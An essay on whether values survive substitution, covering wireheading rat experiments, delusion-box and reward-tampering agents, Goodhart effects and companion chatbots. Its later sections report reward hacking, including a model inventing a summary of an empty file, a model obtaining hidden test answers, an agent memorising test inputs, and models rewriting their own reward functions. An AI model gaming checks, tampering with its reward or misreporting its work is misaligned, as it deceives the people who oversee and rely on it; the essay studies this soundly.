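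Wireheading takes its name from an experiment at McGill University. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported on rats that could press a lever to send a brief current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes. Olds and Milner counted a rat as responding during any 30-second interval in which it pressed the lever at least once.

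The strongest results came from the septal area, near the middle of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, a set of student revision notes, four rats with electrodes there responded for 75 to 92 per cent of the time when the lever worked and for 6 to 21 per cent when it didn't. These figures don't measure how fast the rats pressed, so a rat could score 92 per cent with fewer than two presses a minute.

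Later experiments did measure how fast rats pressed the pedal. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that a rat that received no current pressed it about 25 times in the first hour, because the pedal lay below the only opening in the box, and about five times an hour or less after that. Rats with an electrode at the back of the hypothalamus often pressed 5,000 times an hour, and stimulation at a site in the midbrain produced the highest rates, up to 7,000. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. To reach the pedal, rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone without food for 24 hours would accept for a meal.

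Whether rats respond this way depends on where the electrode is. One rat had an electrode in the septal area, the region that made the 1954 experiment famous. It pressed 1,000 times an hour when Olds allowed it an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in 24 hours when he let it press all day, so its drive therefore wore off. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* (2022) describes rats that press until they drop from exhaustion when the current goes to the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. *Dopamine and Beyond* (2022) adds that rats will choose this stimulation over food and water.

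These experiments support the third premise of the substitutability objection, that a substitute can fill a role at least as well as the original. If we describe the role of food as keeping a rat working for more, the current fills that role better than food. The experiments provide no evidence about the fourth premise, because a rat cannot tell us that it cared about nourishment and regards the current as a fraud.

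### Wanting without liking

For decades, most researchers thought that pressing a lever 5,000 times an hour was a sign of great pleasure. They believed that the brain chemical dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that he shared this view until the late 1980s, and thought that wanting something and liking it were two aspects of the same thing.

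He changed his mind after studying how rats react to tastes. A rat licks its lips at something sweet, so an experimenter can estimate how much it likes a taste without making it work for the food. When researchers changed the rats' dopamine levels, their eagerness for food changed but their reactions to its taste did not. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) reports that more dopamine makes rats run faster towards sweet food and work harder for it. Similarly, people given drugs that block dopamine receptors reported less desire for food, cocaine or heroin but rated them no less pleasant, according to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025).

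The old view also made an odd prediction about addiction. Repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more sensitive. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* points out that if dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and be able to manage with less.

*Wanting what hurts* (2025) reports a more extreme demonstration, in which researchers paired a rod that gives electric shocks with laser stimulation of certain neurons in rats' amygdala. The rats touched the rod about 14 or 15 times on each of three days. Even rats that would not work for the laser alone kept returning to the rod, so liking the stimulation does not easily explain their behaviour.

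*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning* treats cases of wanting something without liking it as departures from the norm, often caused by artificial interference with dopamine. That is a good reason not to conclude from them that people seldom like what they want. It is less reassuring about wireheading, because an electrode is also artificial interference.

Sotala knows of this research and concludes that a machine that learns human values should focus on what people like. He suggests that wanting without liking is closer to an undesired compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. If he is right, his method gives a reason to reject the last substitution, from pleasure to a bare signal. It does not rule out the earlier substitutions, because Ruth likes the simulated letters.

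### Goals about signals and goals about the world

A machine has a reward signal whether or not it feels anything, so the same distinctions matter in the design of artificial agents. Let $h$ be the history of everything an agent has done and observed. A *reinforcement-learning agent*, in the strict sense that theorists use, gets its utility from the reward $r$ in its latest observation:

$$u(h)=r_{|h|}$$

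The other possibility is to give it a utility function $U(s)$ over states of the world. The agent can't see the state $s$ directly, so it has to estimate how probable each state is from its history, and take the average:

$$u(h)=\sum_s P(s\mid h)\,U(s)$$

Both formulas use only information the agent has, but they value evidence differently. Suppose Ruth listens each morning for the rattle of the letterbox, and one day sets up a recording of it. She has succeeded if her goal is to hear a rattle, but if her goal is to have a letter, the rattle is now no evidence of one, because her history includes setting up the recording.

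The first formula has the same structure as function-based preservation when the role is to produce a reward, because other things affect utility only through the signal. But an agent that has always had this goal isn't accepting a substitute when it tampers with the signal, because the signal is all it ever valued. Its designers made the substitution earlier, when they wanted a clean floor or a cured patient and gave the machine a number to represent that outcome.

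### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a *delusion box* between an agent and its surroundings. The box runs any program the agent gives it, and the program can change each observation before it reaches the agent. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four kinds of ideal agent would use the box.

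The reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the existence of such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it would otherwise expect. Trying the box is worth at least $p$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $\bar r$ if the box exists and 1 if it does not, so the agent will certainly use it once

$$p>p\bar r+(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

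An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 needs to be two-thirds sure, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure. An agent that does well without the box is therefore tempted later, but exploration can make it as certain as it needs to be.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves the value of that utility. The agent uses the box to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that would count as success. If the real task takes ten steps and the false evidence takes three, Ring and Orseau's inequality implies that a 1 in 128 probability that the box exists is enough for the agent to choose the box.

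A prediction-seeking agent gets utility from predicting its next observation correctly. Because the world is hard to predict, the agent uses the box to show itself something simple. A knowledge-seeking agent instead seeks observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible, and a sequence it wrote itself rules out very little. It is the only one of the four agents that does not settle into constant use of the box.

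Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments because some steps are not fully proved. They conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment. The reinforcement-learning agent needs to falsify only its reward and can still observe everything else, whereas the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to stop observing the real world.

In a second version of the model, the agent can die because the environment can alter its program, and a damaged agent might stop setting its reward to 1. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to survive. It would watch the world for anything that might switch it off, whereas Nozick's tank suggests a passive life.

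### Why an agent might refuse the box

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard begins his answer to Ring and Orseau with the example of his dogs. They are out of sight, and he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He wants them to be happy, and he judges whether they are by his mental model of the house, built from his observations. A delusion that hid the dogs' condition would make it harder for him to look after them. He can still enjoy a film, because it changes his model of a make-believe world without changing his model of the kitchen.

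His proposal has two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its history, and then computes utility from the state of that model. One of his examples is a guessing game. The world contains a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value, true or false, at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it guesses the next value correctly. It can work out three values in every four and has an even chance on the other, so its average score is

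$$\frac{3\times1+0.5}{4}=0.875$$

The agent can also override its sensor and choose the reading. Hibbard's goal is for the guess to match the variable in the agent's model of the world. If the goal were to match the sensor instead, the agent could set the sensor to agree with every guess and score 1. Under Hibbard's goal, an agent that left the override on could no longer follow the variable and its score would fall to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

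So the agent refuses the box because it needs accurate information to achieve its goal. But if the world followed fixed rules that the agent already knew, further observations would not help it, and Hibbard accepts that it would have no reason to protect them. He also works from two small examples and does not prove a general result.

The agent must also have an accurate model. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with a bad model will suffer simpler disasters first. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a good answer about mistaken models, but it doesn't cover ontological crises, which begin when the model improves.

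Hibbard also proves that the agent would not rewrite its own goal to make self-delusion acceptable, provided that nothing in the environment can read or change its program, that it discounts the future at a constant rate, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges possible rewrites by its present utility function, and by that standard it gains nothing from changing its goal.

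### Tampering with the reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt et al., 2019) uses the same idea. An agent tampers with its reward when it interferes with the process that determines the reward instead of doing the task. Suppose a machine gets a point for every letter from Tom that it brings to Ruth, and finds the file containing this rule. It could edit the file to give a point for every advertisement. A machine that wants as many points as possible has a reason to do so.

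Under *current-reward-function optimization*, the machine predicts what would happen after the edit and scores the result by the rule it has now. It predicts many advertisements and no extra letters, so the edit would not raise its score. Another approach treats the true reward function as a hidden fact that the agent can learn about but not influence. Everitt and his co-authors use causal diagrams to show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, agents built in these ways do not adopt tampering as a means to their ends. The researchers are less hopeful about locking or encrypting the file, because a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences.

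They set aside the case in which the designers wrote the wrong rule. If the file already gave a point for anything that made Ruth feel remembered, the machine could score points by delivering simulated letters, without changing the file.

Everitt and Marcus Hutter describe a subtler problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A utility function that depends only on the real state of the world gives an agent no direct incentive to delude itself. But an agent that is still learning which utility function is correct may manipulate the evidence to favour one that is easier to satisfy.

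Suppose a machine assigns a probability of 0.5 to Ruth having wanted somebody to remember her, and 0.5 to her having wanted to feel remembered. Simulated letters satisfy the second want to a degree of 0.9 and the first not at all, so the machine's expected success is 0.45. If it asks Ruth leading questions until it assigns a probability of 0.9 to the second want, its expected success rises to 0.81, although she is no better off. The remedy resembles the one for the reward file. If the machine evaluates the leading questions using the probabilities it assigned before asking them, its expected success stays at 0.45, so it gains nothing by asking.

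### Do trained systems pursue reward at all?

Ring and Orseau work out what an agent defined to maximize reward would do, but training a system with rewards does not necessarily produce such an agent. Alex Turner, who raised the problem with Sotala's account under the name TurnTrout, argued against assuming that it does in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In training, a reward strengthens whatever processes inside the system led to it. A machine rewarded for bringing letters may come to aim at bringing letters without ever aiming at the reward. Similarly, the child in Sotala's example goes on sharing her toys after the praise stops.

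The natural reply is that training favours whatever earns the most reward. If a system learns how its score is calculated, aiming at the score will earn more than bringing letters whenever the two require different actions, and further training will strengthen that aim. The strength of this reply depends on whether the system ever tries the shortcut. Olds's rats had no interest in the pedal until they happened to step on it. After the first shock they began to search the box, and within a minute or two they had learned to press the pedal. Ring and Orseau assume that their agents have already explored enough to know about the delusion box, which assumes the point that Turner disputes.

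Reports that AI systems cheat on their tests fit either view, because a system could have learned cheating as a habit or be aiming at the score. Researchers could better tell the views apart by moving the source of the score and checking whether the behaviour follows it. If Turner is right about a given system, it may already have goals that refer to the world. It could then refuse a delusion box for Hibbard's reason, and it could also suffer an ontological crisis.

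### When the goal is being rewritten

Suppose a machine's goal is for Tom to write to Ruth, and its model of the world includes Tom. Someone offers to fill Ruth's letterbox with simulated letters. The machine predicts that Tom will not have written them, so it gives the plan a score of 0 and refuses. Nozick thinks people refuse the experience machine in the same way when they judge it by what they already care about.

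Then the machine learns that a company invented Tom, so its goal no longer matches anything in its model. When someone makes the offer again, the machine can no longer prefer a future in which Tom writes, because there is no such future. Simulated letters, letters from Mara and an empty letterbox all score 0. If function-based preservation now replaces the old goal with the goal that Ruth should feel remembered, the simulated letters score highest.

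From that point the safeguards protect the new goal, even if it is a bad translation of the old one. The machine will not deceive itself about whether Ruth feels remembered. Hibbard's result on self-modification implies that it also will not change its goal back to one about real correspondents, because that would be a loss by the standard of its new goal.

The machine would test an edit to its reward file by its old goal, but it need not test the translation that way, because Hibbard's result covers only deliberate changes to the utility function. An agent acquires a better model by looking back over its history, because it cannot use its existing model to judge in advance whether a different one predicts better. Hibbard notes that as learning continues, the terms in the utility function may attach to different parts of the model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he adds that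 the model, and therefore the utility, depends on the agent's whole history. What the machine is aiming at can therefore change through ordinary learning, without any proposal that the old goal could reject.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, an agent can lose a goal without accepting a substitute. Hibbard expects an agent whose terms match nothing to fail or to keep exploring for a match, so the danger comes from the procedure that proposes a new goal. Second, a crisis seldom removes everything an agent values, although a machine that loses its only goal has nothing left to judge a substitute by. Ruth has lost Tom, but she can still turn down the simulated letters because she knows what a forgery is and dislikes being fooled.

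### Keeping the old model as judge

Kaj Sotala recognized part of this problem in a 2015 post. He imagines an AI that has learned to stay in a box and then studies quantum mechanics, in which location may no longer be a basic notion. The AI might conclude that "in the box" means nothing and leave. Sotala contrasts it with a physicist who learns the same theory but still doesn't step out of a sixth-floor window, because she knows that a new definition of location won't change what happens to her when she lands.

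Sotala therefore asks for the AI's rewards to be "defined over models to a sufficient extent to avoid wireheading", citing Hibbard. The AI would then regard it as self-delusion to leave the box by redefining what the box is. When it learns a new concept, it should sort its old concepts in whatever way brings the most reward, with the reward function still defined over the old model. Sotala says he has not worked this out rigorously.

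His two safeguards work differently. Sensation helps keep the physicist sane, since she will still be hungry however she redefines food, but a drug can suppress hunger. A reward defined over a model is harder to fake with a drug, but it depends on what the model's terms refer to, which changes in a crisis. A reader of the post raises the related difficulty that the reward has to respond to what the AI believes has happened, not to a good outcome it only imagines.

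Applying the rule with the old model works well for the box. Classical physics is wrong in theory, but it is still an excellent guide to where large objects are, which is all the rule requires. The AI can therefore keep checking whether it is inside the box in the classical sense. The airspace over the Causbys' farm was a similar case.

Judging by the old model works less well when that model was wrong about the valued thing itself. The believer who has lost her faith could go on judging by a model in which God forgives people. Under that model, a pill never counts as God's forgiveness, so she is protected from the substitute. But forgiveness from the people she has wronged does not count either. If she scores every option by whether God has forgiven her, and believes that there is no God, then taking the pill, apologizing to her sister and doing nothing all score the same.

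## Why would a capable optimizer find the bad substitutes?

The believer who has lost her faith has only three options to score. An *optimizer* is a system that searches for the option that scores highest on some measure. A machine of this kind, acting for her, could compare thousands of options, including some that nobody had thought of.

The strong form of the substitutability objection depends on bad substitutes that need fewer resources or score higher than the original. Ruth might never come across one, but an optimizer searches for options with those advantages.

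If the description of a role leaves out something Ruth valued, the score $\phi$ is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what she values. A *Goodhart effect* occurs when optimizing a proxy weakens or breaks its link to what it stood for. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control.

### Four ways for a score to go wrong

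*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together. Any of them could affect a description of what Tom's letters did for Ruth.

*Regressional* effects occur with any imperfect score, because selecting for a high score usually also selects for a large error in that score. Suppose Ruth tries several pen friends and keeps the one whose first letter cheered her up most. He is probably a good correspondent, but he probably also wrote on a good day or caught her in a good mood, so his later letters will tend to disappoint her.

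*Extremal* effects occur when the search reaches options unlike the ones from which people learned the connection. The most cheering letters Ruth has received came from people who were fond of her. That connection could hold for every letter a friend would write but fail for one that an engineer designed to be ten times as cheering. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of an instrument that measures wind speed well until the wind gets too strong for it, and then gives readings that are too low.

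*Causal* effects occur when someone interferes with whatever produces the score. Tom's affection led him to write, and reading his letter cheered Ruth up. A simulated letter could cheer her up even if Tom felt no affection, and a pill could do so without any letter. Her mood is then no longer evidence of whether anyone is fond of her. Similarly, a teacher who alters the marks in the register raises the scores without anyone having learned anything.

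*Adversarial* effects involve someone else with different aims. The company that invented Tom wants Ruth to keep paying. If she renews her subscription whenever she feels remembered, the company has a reason to produce that feeling as cheaply as it can. According to a well-known story, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

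*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional effects are the easiest of these to beat, because Ruth can use Bayes' theorem to discount a high score by the error she expects. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because the connection may hold in every case she has seen.

### When a high score is still good news

Let $R$ be the score that a filler gets, $V$ the value that Ruth would place on it by her original values, and $E$ the error in the score:

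$$R=V+E$$

Suppose $V$ and $E$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because $V$ and $E$ behave identically, each contributes half of the total on average, so the expected value of a filler that scores $r$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid R=r]=\frac{r}{2}$$

A filler that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, so its score overstates its value. But one that scores 2 is worth only 1 on average, so the highest score is still the best choice. If the errors were three times as large, the expected value would be $r/10$, which still rises with the score. A more capable optimizer would serve Ruth better in both cases, so ordinary noise does not support the strong form of the objection.

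The result changes if very large errors are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this while studying how developers train language models on a learned reward. Their theorem has four conditions:

- $V$ and $E$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite average.
- $E$ is *subexponential*, which means roughly that when two independent errors add up to something enormous, one of them is almost always responsible for nearly all of it.
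- Large values of $V$ are much rarer than large errors. For some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\Pr(V>t)/\Pr(E>t)$ goes to zero as $t$ grows.

Under these conditions, the expected value of a filler that scores at least $t$ approaches the average value of all fillers as $t$ increases, because an enormous score requires either an enormous value or an enormous error, and the error is far more likely. In Ruth's case the average value is 0.

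For example, suppose the error follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. A filler that scores 2 then has an expected value of about 0.7, one that scores 10 about 0.2, and one that scores 20 about 0.1. Ruth should therefore prefer a filler that scores 2 to one that scores 10.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law *weak* when over-optimizing a measure is useless for the true goal and *strong* when it is harmful. The theorem establishes only the weak form. At very high scores, Ruth would do about as well by picking a filler at random. She would do worse than that only if the errors favoured fillers with low value, and then the errors would not be independent of value.

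Errors that depend on value can cause trouble even without extreme results. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are independent and large ones are rare enough, the expected value grows without limit, provided that $V$ itself has no upper limit. They then imagine a score that is exactly right except for fillers of middling value, between −1 and 1, where it has normal errors that average out to zero. The highest scores come almost entirely from those middling fillers, so the expected value can't rise above 1 however high the score. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but their assumptions make it 1, because a better filler needs less luck to reach the same score.)

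When Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers, the scores looked roughly normally distributed. Other researchers had still found that optimizing such scores too hard makes the answers worse, and Kwa's group thinks dependent errors explain this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how such a dependence might arise. If informative answers are both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better. Tom's longest letters may have been his best because he had more news, and a machine that learned from them to favour length might produce twenty pages with no news.

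Nobody has measured the errors in descriptions of what friendship is for. These errors probably depend on value, because someone who writes such a description with real friends in mind is most likely to be wrong about things that only resemble real friends.

### One counterfeit among a thousand

Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit avoids their result. In De Blanc's procedure, no new state can get more utility than the best state in the old model, but such a limit doesn't help if a worthless filler can reach it.

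Suppose 1,000 things could fill the role, and one of them is a counterfeit that has no value but scores highest. A search that samples 10 at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding the counterfeit, while a search of all 1,000 will always find it and pick it for its score.

A longer search also finds better genuine fillers, and this benefit must be weighed against the risk. Suppose each of the 999 genuine fillers has a value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the score measures that value exactly. The best of $n$ genuine fillers is then worth $n/(n+1)$ on average.

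| Fillers in the search | Chance of picking the counterfeit | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.90 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.89 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0 |

A more thorough search helps until it covers about 30 fillers. After that, the best genuine filler it finds hardly improves, but the risk of picking the counterfeit keeps growing. A complete search therefore does worse than a limited one, even though the score is wrong about only one filler in a thousand.

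The example assumes that the counterfeit exists, which is the third premise of the substitutability objection. It shows that the same role description can work well for someone who considers a few options and badly for someone who considers every option. Justice Douglas had to consider buildings, trees, fences and a chicken farm, none of which was a counterfeit use of land.

### When the description leaves something out

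A role description can be accurate about everything it mentions and still omit something that Ruth values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this problem in a model where a person gives a robot a goal. The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the robot's goal mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some.

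If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute that its goal omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute that its goal includes, and get a better score, so it would not yet have settled.

Suppose Ruth values feeling remembered, $F$, and contact with a real person, $K$, and her utility is $F+K$. Neither can be negative, and her resources limit her to combinations with $F^2+K^2\le 100$. She does best with about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. If a machine preserves only the feeling, it will raise $F$ to 10 and let $K$ fall to 0, for a total of 10. Contact disappears only because it uses resources that could go towards the feeling.

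Ruth loses about 4 units here, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below any given level of utility. (Formally, for every level $u$, the possible states with a utility of at least $u$ must form a compact set.) This is true, for example, if each attribute adds less utility per unit of resources as it increases, the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, and a further increase always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Second, the omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whichever attributes its goal mentions.

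It is less clear that contact with reality can fall far enough. Ruth can't have less than no contact, so the damage depends on how bad having none would be. Nozick evidently thought it would be terrible, since he called plugging in a kind of suicide. Someone who regards contact with reality as one good thing among many would lose much less.

For an optimizer to replace real contact, that contact must also compete for resources with the feeling of being remembered. It does in Ruth's case, because one of Tom's letters takes as many resources as twenty simulated ones. But if a friend down the road would visit her anyway, a machine optimizing for that feeling would gain nothing by keeping the friend away.

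Early results may also be misleading. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply their model to a website that chooses what to show its users. The website's goal includes advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but omits the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Ruth might similarly be pleased with the machine for some time, because at first it would supply a feeling she had too little of.

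A description can also mention the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a machine learns its goal from people's judgements, and even slightly confusing what they want with what usually leads to it can produce severe misalignment. Sotala's method also depends on the distinction between means and ends, and he is not sure how sharp it is in people.

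### Do trained systems do this?

AI developers call it *reward hacking* when a system exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing the intended task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a formal definition under which a reward is hackable if optimizing it can reduce the true reward. It adds that most rewards used in practice are hackable to some degree.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests language models in eight settings where they could score well by doing something their developers and users didn't intend. In one, the model had several tasks, including summarizing an article, but the article's file was empty. The check required only an answer in the right format. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up a summary. It could have reported the problem instead, just as a machine could tell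 Ruth that Tom doesn't exist.

Every leading model tested exploited such flaws at least sometimes in most of the settings. A test of whether training was responsible compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning that improves step-by-step reasoning. The rate of exploitation rose in every pair, by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, it rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability rather than a greater inclination to cheat, since before this training the models often got stuck in the more complicated settings and had no chance to cheat.

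METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the test consists of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. A model's score is the length of task it completes half the time. Sol sometimes obtained information about the expected answers that the test was supposed to hide. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a score of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gives a score of over 270 hours.

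Both figures come from the same attempts and differ only in whether a substitute for a solution counts as a solution. Leaving those attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust and notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

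In *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, the largest being to build an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. They scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but often did much worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. Further searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

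Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too strict, because a programmer whose features don't work together may have just made mistakes. But one agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs, which is hard to explain as a mistake.

In their results, stronger models had smaller gaps. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models, although the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent under the best conditions. These findings complicate the example of the thousand fillers, where a more capable optimizer only looks at more fillers. A more capable system may also better understand what the task was for, which would help it avoid the bad substitutes.

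Harder tasks seem to have the opposite effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), hacking became more common as tasks got harder for most models and settings. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems, leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. We would expect this from Ruth's prices, because a substitute becomes more attractive as the original gets more expensive.

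None of these models had to translate a value into a new ontology. The studies show that systems trained on a score can find ways to satisfy it that the people who wrote it would reject, so it would be risky to give such a system a rough description of a role. They don't show how often a bad substitute would fit such a description. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also urges caution about generalizing from such experiments. In one experiment it reviews, models learned to rewrite their own reward functions, but did so less than 1 per cent of the time, and only after artificial training that might not occur naturally.

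### Is there a value beyond the score?

In all these studies, the researchers knew what they wanted. Nobody thinks an invented summary is as good as a summary of a real article. A defender of function-based preservation can say that Ruth's case is different.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends". If Ruth wanted nothing from Tom's letters except to feel remembered, the score for feeling remembered would measure her goal directly, not through a proxy. $V$ and $R$ would be the same, $E$ would always be 0, and the highest-scoring of the thousand fillers would be the best one, even if it looked odd or counterfeit.

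The objector therefore can't use Goodhart effects to prove that Ruth would reject the simulated letters, because calling their high score an error already assumes that she would. Goodhart effects show only that if she would reject them, even a small mistake in the description may be enough for an optimizer to choose them. The defender can't use the score to prove that she would accept them either, because a perfect substitute and a perfect counterfeit would both score highly.

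The forum essay *Goodhart* argues that we should learn what people value without assuming they have one true set of values. It suggests comparing a procedure for working out someone's values with reasonable alternatives. If Ruth's values are partly indeterminate, there may be no fact about whether some fillers are counterfeits, but the procedures could still agree about others. If every reasonable interpretation of her choices ranks Tom's letters above simulated ones, that is enough for the objection.

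One test of whether Ruth cares who wrote a letter is whether she would pay to find out. If she only wants to feel remembered, the answer can't help her and might spoil the feeling, so if she would still pay, she probably cares who wrote it. She might just be curious, so it would also help to see whether she acts on the answer, for example by no longer replying to letters that she still enjoys reading.

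Ruth's judgements about the past are also evidence of what she wanted. Suppose she learns that a letter that delighted her was meant for another Ruth. If delight was all she wanted, she got it and can only be sorry that it is over, so if she thinks she was wrong to be delighted, she wanted something else.

The hidden tests in *SpecBench* suggest a more systematic method. Someone could use some of Ruth's judgements to describe the role of Tom's letters, and then check whether the description predicts other judgements they had set aside. The judgements set aside should include comparisons between letters that would feel exactly the same to her. If she still prefers one such letter to another after hearing about status quo bias, the description is a proxy. If she is indifferent in every such case, the defender is probably right.

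We should ask her about the fillers with the highest scores, because an optimizer would choose those. Choosing fillers at random would not be enough. If a description is wrong about one filler in a thousand, a check of ten random fillers will miss the mistake 99 per cent of the time.

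## Can a fuller description of the role exclude bad substitutes?

If Ruth's description of the role admits a bad substitute, she can add whatever it left out. She might start by saying that Tom's letters cheered her up. A pill could do that too, so she adds that she has to believe someone cares about her. A simulated letter could still meet that description, so she adds something more. But each addition may also exclude substitutes she would have welcomed. If she continues until the description fits only Tom, she will have nothing to transfer the value to when she loses him.

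### Five descriptions of a friendship

| What friendship gave Ruth | What else could supply it |
|---|---|
| A pleasant feeling | A drug |
| The feeling, with the belief that someone cares about her | The experience machine |
| Company that responds to what she says | A chatbot |
| Another mind that knows her and cares about her | Another friend |
| Tom, with the history they share | No one else |

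Descriptions lower in the table are more demanding, though not in every respect. Someone who knows she is talking to a chatbot may enjoy its company without believing that it cares about her, and a friend who does care about her may write letters she finds dull.

"Another mind that knows her and cares about her" seems to suit Ruth. It includes a new friend and excludes simulated letters, so a description doesn't have to be either too loose or too strict. But we chose it by asking which substitutes she would accept, and the chatbot could be enough for someone who only wanted company in the evenings. The description also has to work for cases Ruth hasn't considered. If Tom developed dementia and forgot who she was, he would no longer know her, yet she might still count him as a friend.

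No one can observe caring directly, either. A person or machine looking for a new friend for Ruth would have to rely on signs such as attentive replies, which a chatbot can also produce.

### What studies of companion chatbots measure

Companion chatbots are programs designed to converse as a friend would. Researchers have tested whether they relieve loneliness, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure and when.

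Chatbots do well when researchers ask people how they feel straight after a conversation. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) had people spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. They recruited 601 people, but about half failed a comprehension check, and the final comparison included 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a stranger. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the stranger. Both effects were small and almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.24 standard deviations. Loneliness rose by about 5 points among people who did nothing.

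Another group talked to the chatbot after the researchers told them it was a person. Only 37 per cent believed this, and the analysis left out the rest. Among the 32 who remained, who may have been unusually trusting, loneliness fell by 9.9 points, or 0.30 standard deviations. Asking them how lonely they felt after the researchers told them the truth would have helped to show how much of the relief depended on believing they were talking to a person.

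In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model different instructions. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, but an assistant that gave no emotional responses reduced it by only 2.1. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the difference. The researchers measured this feeling by asking, for example, whether the chatbot "put itself in my shoes", and someone could agree even if the chatbot has no point of view of its own. In their week-long study, participants felt less lonely after each day's conversation, by 0.20 standard deviations on average. But loneliness also declined over the week in a group that did not use the chatbot, so the study is better evidence of repeated short-term relief than of a benefit that builds up.

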